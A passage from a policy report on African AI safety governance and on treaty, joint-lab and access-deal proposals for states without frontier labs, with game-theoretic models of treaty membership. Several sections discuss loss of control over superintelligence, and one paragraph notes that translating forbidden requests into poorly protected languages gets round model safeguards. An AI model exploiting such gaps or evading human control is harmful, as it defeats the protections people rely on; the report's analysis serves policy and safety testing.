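By the summer of 2025 the AU had appointed the expert group that the strategy called for, but other work has been slower. In its *Communiqué* (2026), issued after the April meeting, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to speed up an unfinished Common African Position on AI. It also told the Commission to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI, which is less than the centre specifically for safety and security that the strategy had promised. Members must carry out the Council's decisions, but here the Council asked little of them beyond faster work on their national AI strategies.

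The Council's concerns included cybercrime, disinformation and the use of AI as a weapon. It did not mention biological weapons or the risk that people could lose control of an advanced system, and it referred to "meaningful human control" only once, in relation to the law of war. More recently, the AU called on governments to include AI-driven threats in their national plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*).

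Dersso and Habu want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, drones, job losses, surveillance, and the power and water that data centres use. They think the AU should take AI's dangers more seriously, but even they don't ask it to work on catastrophic risk. They also warn that several parts of the AU are running separate AI projects, which could produce conflicting policies.

### How African governments write and speak about AI

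The AU's priorities are much like those of its members. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the AU, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and rated it by hand because they thought the collection was too small and varied for computer methods.

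They rated each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and specificity about institutions and enforcement. They also distinguished "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones. Structural risks include a few companies or states gaining too much power through AI, and advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people.

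All fourteen strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. On safety, two scored high, five medium to high, one medium and six low. Ten of the governments and organisations appear in both sets of documents:

| | Safety in strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya, African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |
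| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |

Four governments gave safety more weight in their strategies than in their public statements, and only South Africa did the reverse. Ministers may rarely mention in public the safeguards that their officials write into strategies.

Iluobe and Selvan write in one place that structural risks get little attention, and in another that they seem to get none. Their own evidence fits the milder claim better, since they note that Kenya's strategy treats the power of large technology platforms as a problem and that the AU's strategy at least mentions existential risk. They did not count how often risks from advanced AI appear.

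The ratings also depend on judgement, and the researchers don't report whether a second reader would have agreed with them. They had to leave out some statements for lack of translations. Still, the main finding seems sound, and it probably understates the pattern across the continent, because most African countries have no AI strategy.

### The African Agenda for AI Safety

Segun and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for changing these priorities. They start from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in 41 African countries. They found some in only 11. Kenya was the only country with evidence of government policy, government action and work by outside organisations. The data end in November 2023, so the position has probably improved since. The plan has five parts:

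1. Base AI rules on human rights, and give the communities most at risk a say in how governments and companies use AI.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute to test models built in Africa, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach students, officials and the public about AI and its dangers, through school lessons, campaigns and free online courses.
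4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a first mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on incidents and negotiate with AI companies on behalf of all members.

Joint negotiation may be the most useful of these ideas for a frontier AI safety regime. A lab can easily ignore a request from one government with a small market, but it would find it harder to refuse 55 governments that required incident reports, or tests in their main languages, as a condition of public contracts.

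The plan has so far led to a university centre rather than a continental institute. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, has a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the plan, lead the hub, according to the *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) of the Global Center on AI Governance, which Adams also runs. IDRC describes the hub as the twelfth lab in its African network and the first to focus on policy and governance.

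One of the hub's main projects works with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls. This could fill a gap, but it is very different from evaluating frontier models. The hub also relies on money from two foreign governments, whose priorities may change.

Other parts of the plan have advanced in smaller ways. More than 1,000 people registered for a free AI course run by the Global Center on AI Governance. A national survey that the organisation helped run found that about two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, so many more people could use such a course. In February 2026, fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched a network to gather evidence of harm from AI. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the new centre aims to make African businesses less dependent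 on foreign assessments.

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a supervised trial scheme for new AI products. But Orembo, who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models (*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, 2026). Like Segun and colleagues, she favours a regional institute working through the AU, because few African countries could build one alone. Africa seems to have no continent-wide early warning system for AI misuse yet.

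### Disagreement at the United Nations

Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Three days later Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI "to wage war", but stressed what it could do for health, education and farming, as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

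The speech doesn't mean that Nigeria opposes regulation. It had signed the ministers' statement on severe AI risks in Seoul, its draft rules would place demanding duties on AI companies, and Iluobe and Selvan gave its strategy their highest rating for safety. Shettima was probably objecting to a discussion of AI that starts with its dangers. Nigeria might accept a rule that required testing the most capable models if it didn't delay the country's access to useful ones.

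South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to their minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called for Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules" and for more mineral processing on the continent. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt and supported the UN's Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to help countries develop AI skills and infrastructure. Cobalt gives its producers little leverage over chipmakers, so these speeches are more convincing as arguments about fairness than as threats.

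In February 2026, heads of state made the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's official champion for AI. He seems closer to Nigeria's view than to Kenya's. Iluobe and Selvan quote a headline from Ethiopia's state broadcaster in which he says, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

African governments could probably agree quickly on access to computing power, support for African languages and more seats in international meetings. They would find it harder to agree on limits for frontier models. If the Common African Position has to satisfy all of them, it may be weaker than the Call that Kenya and South Africa have already signed. The two countries could still support the Call, but they would lose the advantage of speaking for the continent.

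### What African states could offer a safety regime

The most obvious contribution African governments can make is their 54 votes at the UN. If all 193 members vote, an ordinary resolution needs 97 votes, so African governments and 43 other states could renew the Global Dialogue, whose mandate runs out after its 2027 session. Blocking a decision that requires a two-thirds majority would take 65 votes, eleven more than African governments have. These figures assume that they vote together, but larger powers can offer each of them loans, aid or technology to vote differently.

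African testers could also find faults that others miss. Orembo cites the UN's scientific panel, which described AI systems that translated the word for "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The safety institutes' joint exercise, which included Kiswahili, showed that safeguards also vary between languages. A weak safeguard in Hausa or Amharic endangers more than the speakers of those languages, because anyone can translate a forbidden request into a poorly protected language and translate the answer back. For a regime concerned with biological weapons, testing for these weaknesses may be the continent's most valuable technical contribution. Testers can begin with models that are already public.

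Local knowledge would also help to detect misuse. Segun and colleagues describe how OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI could see what the accounts were producing, but people in Ghana would be better at judging which false story might lead to violence. The AU already has a Continental Early Warning System for conflicts, and in April the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to add AI tools, which would help to predict conflicts. The AU could also use the system to collect reports of AI misuse and pass them to labs and safety institutes.

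Data centres are a more distant prospect. According to Segun and colleagues, Africa has about 2% of the world's data centres and less than 1% of its supercomputers, and Dersso and Habu note that nearly half of its people have no electricity. But Chinese and American companies are expanding there, and Huawei alone plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. Governments could require operators to register large AI clusters and admit inspectors before any such clusters exist and powerful tenants can object, though a country that badly needs investment might hesitate to be the first to do so.

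African governments can also give or refuse their consent to a safety regime. Their refusal would not stop the United States and China from limiting their own labs. However, a regime that restricted chip exports or the release of open models would affect African users, and governments that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to enforce them. African states have accepted strict limits that they helped to write, such as the Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans nuclear weapons from the continent. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and came into force in 2009.

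### Is catastrophic risk a distant priority?

A health minister who can't pay enough nurses has good reasons to leave frontier AI to others. The danger is uncertain, the labs are abroad, and one poor country's efforts would hardly change the odds of a catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who argues that Africa should not even talk about AI while so many people lack electricity.

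Orembo makes a more careful case, similar to Galdon Clavell and Magaard's criticism of the safety institutes. She accepts that cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control deserve attention, but points to harms that already threaten people's livelihoods. For example, credit-scoring systems exclude informal workers, and automated welfare systems may offer no way to appeal. Many proposed safeguards also assume that courts, regulators and journalists will act on what companies disclose, which is less likely where those institutions are weak.

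The main reply is that African countries would face a catastrophe with the least protection. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe (2026) argues that the continent is more exposed to harm from AI and has less infrastructure and influence to respond with. A pandemic is probably the clearest example. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with most people in rich countries. Segun and colleagues recount how false rumours during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. AI makes such rumours much easier to produce. If someone used AI to create a new pathogen, the same countries could again wait longest for a vaccine.

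Iluobe and Selvan also warn against waiting, because other governments are writing the rules now and may be reluctant to change them later. They reject the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that have already met their basic needs.

Exposure to a danger does not by itself justify spending money on it, since a country may be unable to reduce the danger. A poor government would probably get more protection from better disease surveillance, which also helps against natural outbreaks, than from its own laboratory for testing frontier models. Exposure is a more convincing argument for cheap or shared measures, such as voting for incident reporting or pooling language tests. If a shared testing institute cost $10 million a year and the AU's 55 members split this equally, each would pay roughly $180,000 a year. The institute would still depend on frontier AI labs for early access to closed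 models.

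## Proposals for joint action by states without frontier labs

A government without a frontier lab can rarely change a lab's behavior on its own, so researchers and campaigners have drawn up plans for such governments to act together. The four most developed plans differ mainly in how they treat the United States. Under one plan, participating governments would sanction it if necessary, while under another they would help it win its race with China. Three of the plans are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task.

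### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They start from the position of a country that can neither win the race to build it nor halt the race alone. Such a country could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Conjecture and ControlAI think this is a bad bet, because the superpower might lose control of its AI or have no further use for its allies.

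Governments could sign the treaty early, but it would take effect only once the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This would spare early signatories heavy costs before the group had any power. Once the treaty was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

If a state continued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and then possibly with targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Members would agree the red lines and responses in advance, which would make it harder for a superpower to single out one of them for retaliation.

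The aim is to bring the United States and China into the treaty. Each new member would add to the disadvantages of staying outside, until one superpower realised it could isolate the other by joining. The plan depends on starting early, because leaders in Washington or Beijing who believed superintelligence was within reach might accept almost any temporary loss to get it. The treaty's designers acknowledge that even full isolation might not stop them.

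The import restrictions would also hurt the members. Nearly all of the best models come from the United States and China, so a strict version would immediately cut members off from them. Governments that protested when they lost access to one new model for nineteen days in June 2026 would be choosing to lose access for much longer.

### The 20% rule

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia look like the natural core of such a group. The table gives their rounded figures for 2026, with GDP at market exchange rates.

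| Members | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core group | 30% | 0.76 billion | 9% |
| Core group and India | 34% | 2.2 billion | 27% |
| Core group and all of Africa | 33% | 2.3 billion | 28% |
| Core group, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Bangladesh | 34% | 1.7 billion | Just over 20% |

The core group easily passes the GDP test. It would still pass, with about 23%, if the treaty measured GDP by purchasing power. But the group is roughly 900 million people short of 20% of the world's population, which is about 1.66 billion.

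Apart from China, only India could close that gap alone. African countries could close it together, but it would take roughly the nine most populous, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Egypt. The four countries in the last row would barely be enough, so if Japan then changed its mind, the treaty would not take effect.

The population test therefore gives considerable influence to governments such as India's and Nigeria's, which showed little enthusiasm for limits on frontier AI in their UN speeches in September. Either could ask for major concessions in return for joining, such as guaranteed access to chips.

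China is also making offers to some of these countries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil and ten African countries among the founders of the organisation that China proposed. They could formally belong to both groups, but the treaty would require them to restrict AI trade with China until China joined.

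### Leicht's objections and his alternative

Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to constrain the superpowers from outside, but thinks those requirements show that it can't work. Members would have to stake everything on the plan, with no way to back down if it went badly, and each could gain a lot by leaving. He doubts that governments with such different politics would accept these terms, especially since they include threatening a long-standing ally's digital infrastructure.

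He also thinks promoting the plan does harm. Governments short of money and worried about their standing would distrust advisers who asked them to sacrifice national interests for the world. Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent, which could turn them against AI safety at home.

Leicht wants safety advocates in these countries to work on how AI affects their own populations. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, so he suggests investing in technologies that protect against misuse. European rearmament offers money and political support for this. He also wants governments to plan for the possibility that American labs will take over work and income that those governments can't tax, and to avoid wars that might break out as some countries get powerful AI before others.

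*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns both against assuming that good AI will always be available somewhere and against concluding that every country must build its own.

The treaty's supporters can reply that Leicht's alternative would do nothing to stop a lab in California from losing control of a model. Better defences help against fraud and many cyberattacks, but some dangers may be too hard to defend against, and a superintelligent system might find ways around human defences. For someone who takes that danger seriously, a treaty with a small chance of success could still be worth trying.

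In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, argues that inspectors could enforce a ban because advanced chips come from few suppliers and satellites can see large data centres. This may not last, since better algorithms and chips could make dangerous projects small enough to hide. Miotti, however, asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead the international effort. That would remove most of the difficulties Leicht describes, but it would also make a coalition against the United States unnecessary.

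Leicht seems right about the treaty as a plan for the next year or two. Only six governments without frontier labs signed November's Paris Call, even though it carries no penalties, and many more seem unlikely to agree to isolate the United States economically. The treaty might become more realistic after a disaster, when governments would be looking for an existing text.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

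In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would begin with the United States and China and that other states would join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence built with today's methods likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that a developer elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused, so the agreement has to cover the whole world.

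The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach this limit in about seven hours. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, so the ban would stop many companies well behind the frontier, probably including Mistral. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

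The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be trained with 10²² in a little over four years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

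An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, each with a veto. States that control part of the AI supply chain might get seats later, but the draft doesn't guarantee them. The Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other member states, which could only recommend changes. A state such as the Netherlands or Kenya would therefore be accepting rules that the United States and China could rewrite.

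In exchange, members would get protection from a danger they can't control alone. MIRI also suggests giving them access to supervised computing power for useful applications, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If an outside state tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring costs would be large relative to their economies.

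Scher and colleagues mention that the superpowers could give other states a more important role by putting key AI infrastructure in third countries. A host country could seize or destroy the infrastructure if its owner left the agreement, but the host would need to be strong enough to act against a superpower or have the other superpower's firm support.

The plan depends most of all on political will in Washington and Beijing, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is still insufficient. They therefore describe a gradual path that begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a newer plan that also starts with the two countries. It proposes a "verified slowdown" between them, as part of a deal among all the major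 powers, that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

MIRI also assumes that the two superpowers could get nearly all other states to take part. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two trends that would make this harder: AI development could spread to more countries, and more states could stop aligning clearly with either power. A successful frontier project in Europe would contribute to both.

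### A jointly built frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to keep up alone. Members would build models together at a few central sites, under managers who could act quickly, and share the results according to what each had contributed. The memo compares the idea to CERN and Airbus. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

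The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading cluster about $21 billion. A lab needs many runs and experiments to stay at the frontier, so these figures cover only part of the bill. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, tries to price the whole project over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
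| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, a range that includes his headline figure of $500 billion. He stresses that they are informed guesses. Some are not quite consistent with each other. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives they would cost less than $5 billion.

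The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht sees as the most likely founders, would pay about 0.5% of their combined GDP each year. That is affordable, but Brookings notes that five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Leicht thinks the project could spend less because it wouldn't have to serve billions of users at first. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that every six months of delay adds around $100 billion to the cost, so the total may now be closer to $600 billion.

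Dependence on the United States may be a bigger obstacle than money. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at first, American coding agents, so the US government could stop it before it had a model of its own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a US block on chips by withholding chipmaking machines and materials, as well as memory if South Korea joined. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby the US government to let sales continue. Leicht calls this a very risky bet that would use up most of the members' leverage.

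Leicht and the memo disagree most clearly about what happens if the project falls short. The memo says the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because members would still gain skilled researchers, data and better public services. Leicht thinks a model a few months behind the frontier would be a poor return on this much money. He argues that if the United States kept its best models to itself, second-best ones wouldn't protect anyone, and if it kept selling them, members could buy them for much less. The memo seems right that partial success would have some value, but that isn't a good argument for spending $500 billion. Leicht expects no group of treasuries to pay for the project.

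### Would a third project make AI safer?

In the memo's optimistic case, the new lab would compete for researchers by being more responsible, and other labs would have to improve to keep their staff. Member states would also have more say in international negotiations. A publicly owned lab without impatient investors could more easily delay a release, and governments with different interests would share control of it.

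But the project would be meant to reduce dependence on the United States, which it would do only by catching up. Leicht's version would copy the structure of today's leading labs and hire their staff, and it would need to move quickly before political support fades. Ministers who had asked voters for $500 billion would find it very hard to stop just short of a working frontier model. The American and Chinese labs might also speed up if they saw a third competitor approaching.

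A new frontier lab would probably become another competitor in the AI race unless its members first agreed to binding limits. The memo makes responsible development a goal but sets no level of danger at which work would stop. Members could write such a limit into the founding agreement, let outside testers check it, and promise to join any pause that the United States and China both accepted. They would have to do this before construction began, when none of them would have a model to give up.

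### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, advises middle powers not to build a frontier model. It thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, and that the US rivalry with China is the middle powers' best source of leverage. It recommends that they support the United States and insist in return on the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

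The plan has two stages. In the first, governments build leverage against being cut off. They host secure data centres for American labs, use AI widely, buy shares in the labs and invest in factories and robots. This might be enough to keep their countries prosperous. A company needs premises, workers, suppliers and customers to make money from AI, and most of these are outside the United States.

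The second stage applies if the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Its allies would first ask for a pause. If that failed, they would demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought points out that this commitment would bind only if no future American government could retrain or replace the system. The United States would therefore have to permanently give up some of its military and political power to AI, and outsiders could hardly verify that it had.

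The first stage also has a weakness. A government can't bargain for access if it has no alternative, so Forethought wants middle powers to be ready to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it the chips and machines that the United States needs. Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would have to threaten the United States, which protects them, with supplying China, which they fear. The United States might not believe the threat, and if it did, it might punish them before they could carry it out.

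Being helpful doesn't guarantee access, since Britain helped to test Fable 5 and still got no exemption in June. A written contract with compensation for interruptions would be better than relying on goodwill, though an American president could still override it in an emergency.

### Separate deals

The United States could undermine a coalition by offering one member a separate deal. Leicht suggests that Britain, for example, might find it hard to refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted a similar deal, limiting its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

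A simple calculation shows why such offers are hard to resist. Suppose a member of the superintelligence treaty values the treaty's success at $1 trillion. It thinks the chance of success is 20% if it stays and 15% if it leaves, so leaving would reduce the treaty's expected value to it by $50 billion. Staying exposes it to $30 billion of American tariffs. If the United States offers to drop the tariffs and add $40 billion in chips and investment, the member gains $70 billion by leaving, which exceeds the $50 billion loss, so it leaves. The next member is then easier to persuade, because the treaty looks less likely to succeed and fewer countries share the cost.

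A country that leaves the treaty still benefits if the others prevent a catastrophe. The treaty's supporters have suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, and in this example a fine of more than $20 billion would change the decision. They rely even more on governments being convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy its country would value success at far more than $1 trillion, and no investment package could compensate for that. Few governments seem to hold this view today.

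A joint frontier project has an advantage in keeping its members together, because they can deny its benefits to any country that leaves. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they can't take back. A country that left would lose its share of the company and its guaranteed access to the model. Members might still be tempted to leave, particularly in the early years, before there was a model to lose access to.

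Forethought's plan risks making governments compete to offer the best terms. If Japan accepts access that the United States can withdraw at any time, South Korea will struggle to get a firmer promise. Middle powers could avoid this by agreeing on minimum terms, such as a notice period before access ends, before any of them negotiates. Chatham House describes a more extreme choice, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology and gives up collective leverage.

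### Which plans can governments combine?

The two treaties are the most compatible of these proposals. Conjecture and ControlAI designed theirs to pressure countries into joining an inspection system, and they point to MIRI's draft as a suitable system. If the United States and China began to negotiate seriously, the smaller coalition could drop its sanctions and join them.

Neither treaty would allow a jointly built frontier model while a ban is in force. MIRI does mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting restrictions later, and a public lab with members on several continents might be a good starting point. Leicht treats the joint model as a fallback in case access deals fail, but governments would need to start building it years before they knew whether they needed it.

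Combining access deals with the superintelligence treaty would be much harder, because both depend on the same machines and materials. The Netherlands can't promise the United States a steady supply of lithography equipment in return for access to models and also threaten to cut off that supply if American labs go too far. The coercion shield would create the same conflict. A government could sign short-term access agreements that let it join a safety treaty later, although the United States would probably offer less for them.

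Some measures would be useful under any of the plans. Domestic data centres could run American models under an access deal, train a joint model, or serve as monitored facilities under MIRI's agreement. Defences against cyberattacks and new diseases would help even if every negotiation failed. Governments could start on both now, before deciding how far to trust the United States.

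## Whether wide membership strengthens or weakens an agreement

Some proposed AI treaties would start with the United States and China alone, others with a large group of countries that have no frontier labs. Researchers have argued about this kind of choice for decades, mostly for agreements on trade, pollution and weapons. They compare agreements by breadth, the number of states that belong, and by depth, how much the agreement changes its members' behavior. A common view is that negotiators can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The evidence for this is mixed, and for AI the answer probably depends on how many states could cause a catastrophe.

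### Why a large group might settle for less

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though other members rarely punish violations. They had concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues thought that states kept their promises mainly because they had promised little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

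SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to grow by 40% between its signing and 1985. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, looks much more ambitious, but most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

Deeper promises are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

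This affects membership because a reluctant state may insist on weaker terms before it signs, or break stronger ones afterwards. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaving such states out could let the others set a higher standard and enforce it. In 1996 they were careful about this. Asked whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community, they wrote, "We do not know." Two years later they claimed that agreements which start small tend to become deeper than those which start large, a passage quoted by Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

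A useful AI agreement may have to include the reluctant state. At the AI summits, for example, American objections seem to have weakened the texts more than adding new signatories did.

### Twenty equal states

The economist Scott Barrett studied problems in which one country's restraint benefits every country, including those that do nothing. No world government can enforce a treaty on such a problem, so the treaty holds only if each member prefers staying to leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) found that these treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) explains why more clearly, using a simpler model.

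Suppose 20 identical states could each hold back some dangerous kind of AI development. A state that holds back loses 4.5 units but gives each of the 20 states, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that held back alone would have a net loss of 3.5, so without a treaty no state does. The table shows what each state would get if every treaty member held back and the other states did not.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
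|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 15.5 | – |

Suppose that each state that holds back bears a cost of 4.5 and gives every state, member or not, a benefit of 1. Four members would each lose 0.5 by holding back, so they wouldn't do it. Five members would each gain 0.5. If one of them left, the other four would stop holding back and the state that left would get nothing, so it stays. A sixth state would get 1.5 as a member but gets 5 as an outsider, so it stays out. The group is stable at five, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

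The five members produce a total gain of 77.5 for the 20 states, a quarter of the 310 that full cooperation would bring. Each of the 15 non-members gains ten times as much as each member.

The stable group grows if states have to give up more to show restraint. If each gives up 19.5, all 20 states have to take part before any of them gains, and none has a reason to leave. But each then gains only 0.5, for a total of 10. Barrett concludes that a treaty can keep nearly every country as a member only when there is little to gain from it.

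He also thinks Downs and colleagues may have blamed the wrong problem. Even if every member of a treaty could be trusted to comply, other countries could still refuse to join, and no rule of international law obliges them to join. Getting states to join may therefore be harder than getting members to comply.

Most real environmental agreements are larger than Barrett's model suggests. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, reports an average of 25 members and offers an explanation. If a treaty limits emissions but leaves investment in clean technology to each member, a short agreement discourages investment, because a country with better technology will face demands for larger cuts in the next round. If a country stays out, the others can sign just a short agreement and wait for it to return. The prospect of that delay gives the country a reason to join at the start.

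### When any state could cause the disaster

In Barrett's model, countries that stay out of a treaty reduce its benefits but can't eliminate them. But a new disease or an AI system that has escaped human control might start in one country and reach all the others, however careful they had been.

Suppose each state without effective controls has a 2% chance of causing such a disaster in any year, and these chances are independent. With *n* such states, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 4% for two states and 18% for ten. Over a decade, the chance rises to about 33% for two states and 87% for ten.

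In this case, an agreement among a small group of states can leave most of the danger in place. Bringing the first of ten states under control cuts the yearly risk by about 1.7 percentage points, and bringing in the last cuts it by 2 points. The last few states to join are therefore at least as valuable as the first few, and they may be aware of this when they negotiate their terms.

But some states pose more risk than others. The next table compares a deep agreement that removes all the risk posed by two states with a shallow one that halves the risk posed by all ten.

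| Yearly risk from each state | No agreement | Deep agreement between two states | Shallow agreement among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% from each of ten | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| 8% from each of two, 0.25% from each of eight | 17% | 2% | 9% |

The shallow agreement is better in the first row, and the deep one is much better in the second, provided it covers the two dangerous states. If the other eight states signed a perfect treaty without those two, the risk would fall only from 17% to 15%.

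Both models use invented numbers for illustration. The risks from different countries may not be independent, since labs copy each other's methods and one frightening accident could make all of them more careful.

Barrett's model best fits a slowdown in frontier AI development, because a lab that slows down falls behind its competitors while everyone shares the extra safety. The model with independent risks fits the escape of a dangerous system, the theft of a model from a badly protected data centre, and the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

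Loss of control over the most capable systems is now closer to the second row of the table, because very few countries have the labs and chips to build such systems. Misuse of open or stolen models is closer to the first row, since many countries have enough chips to run one. As the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls, more dangers will probably move from the second row towards the first. An agreement might therefore start with a few members but need many more later.

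Cooperation also depends on what governments believe about the risks and rewards. Barrett points out that each industrial country would have banned ozone-damaging chemicals on its own because it had so much to gain. Similarly, a government that expected its own lab to cause a catastrophe would have good reason to stop the lab without a treaty. Cooperation is hardest when a government expects to keep most of the profits and believes the danger is small or shared with other countries.

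### What studies of real agreements have found

Gilligan's article is the best-known challenge to the supposed trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments. Gilligan argues that new members weaken an agreement only when everyone has to adopt the same policy. Countries that share a currency, for example, have to share an interest rate, so a member that tolerates high inflation affects all the others. A pollution treaty can set a different limit for each country, so admitting a reluctant member doesn't have to loosen the limits on the rest. The article supports this argument with a bargaining model and historical examples, but no statistical sample.

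In one of his examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth country would emit 2. A treaty among all five brings the total down to about 2.2. If the four leave out the fifth, the total is about 3.5, and the four pollute more than they would under the wider treaty. Even a modest cut by the fifth country makes the treaty more attractive to the others, so the country that drafts it can ask more of them.

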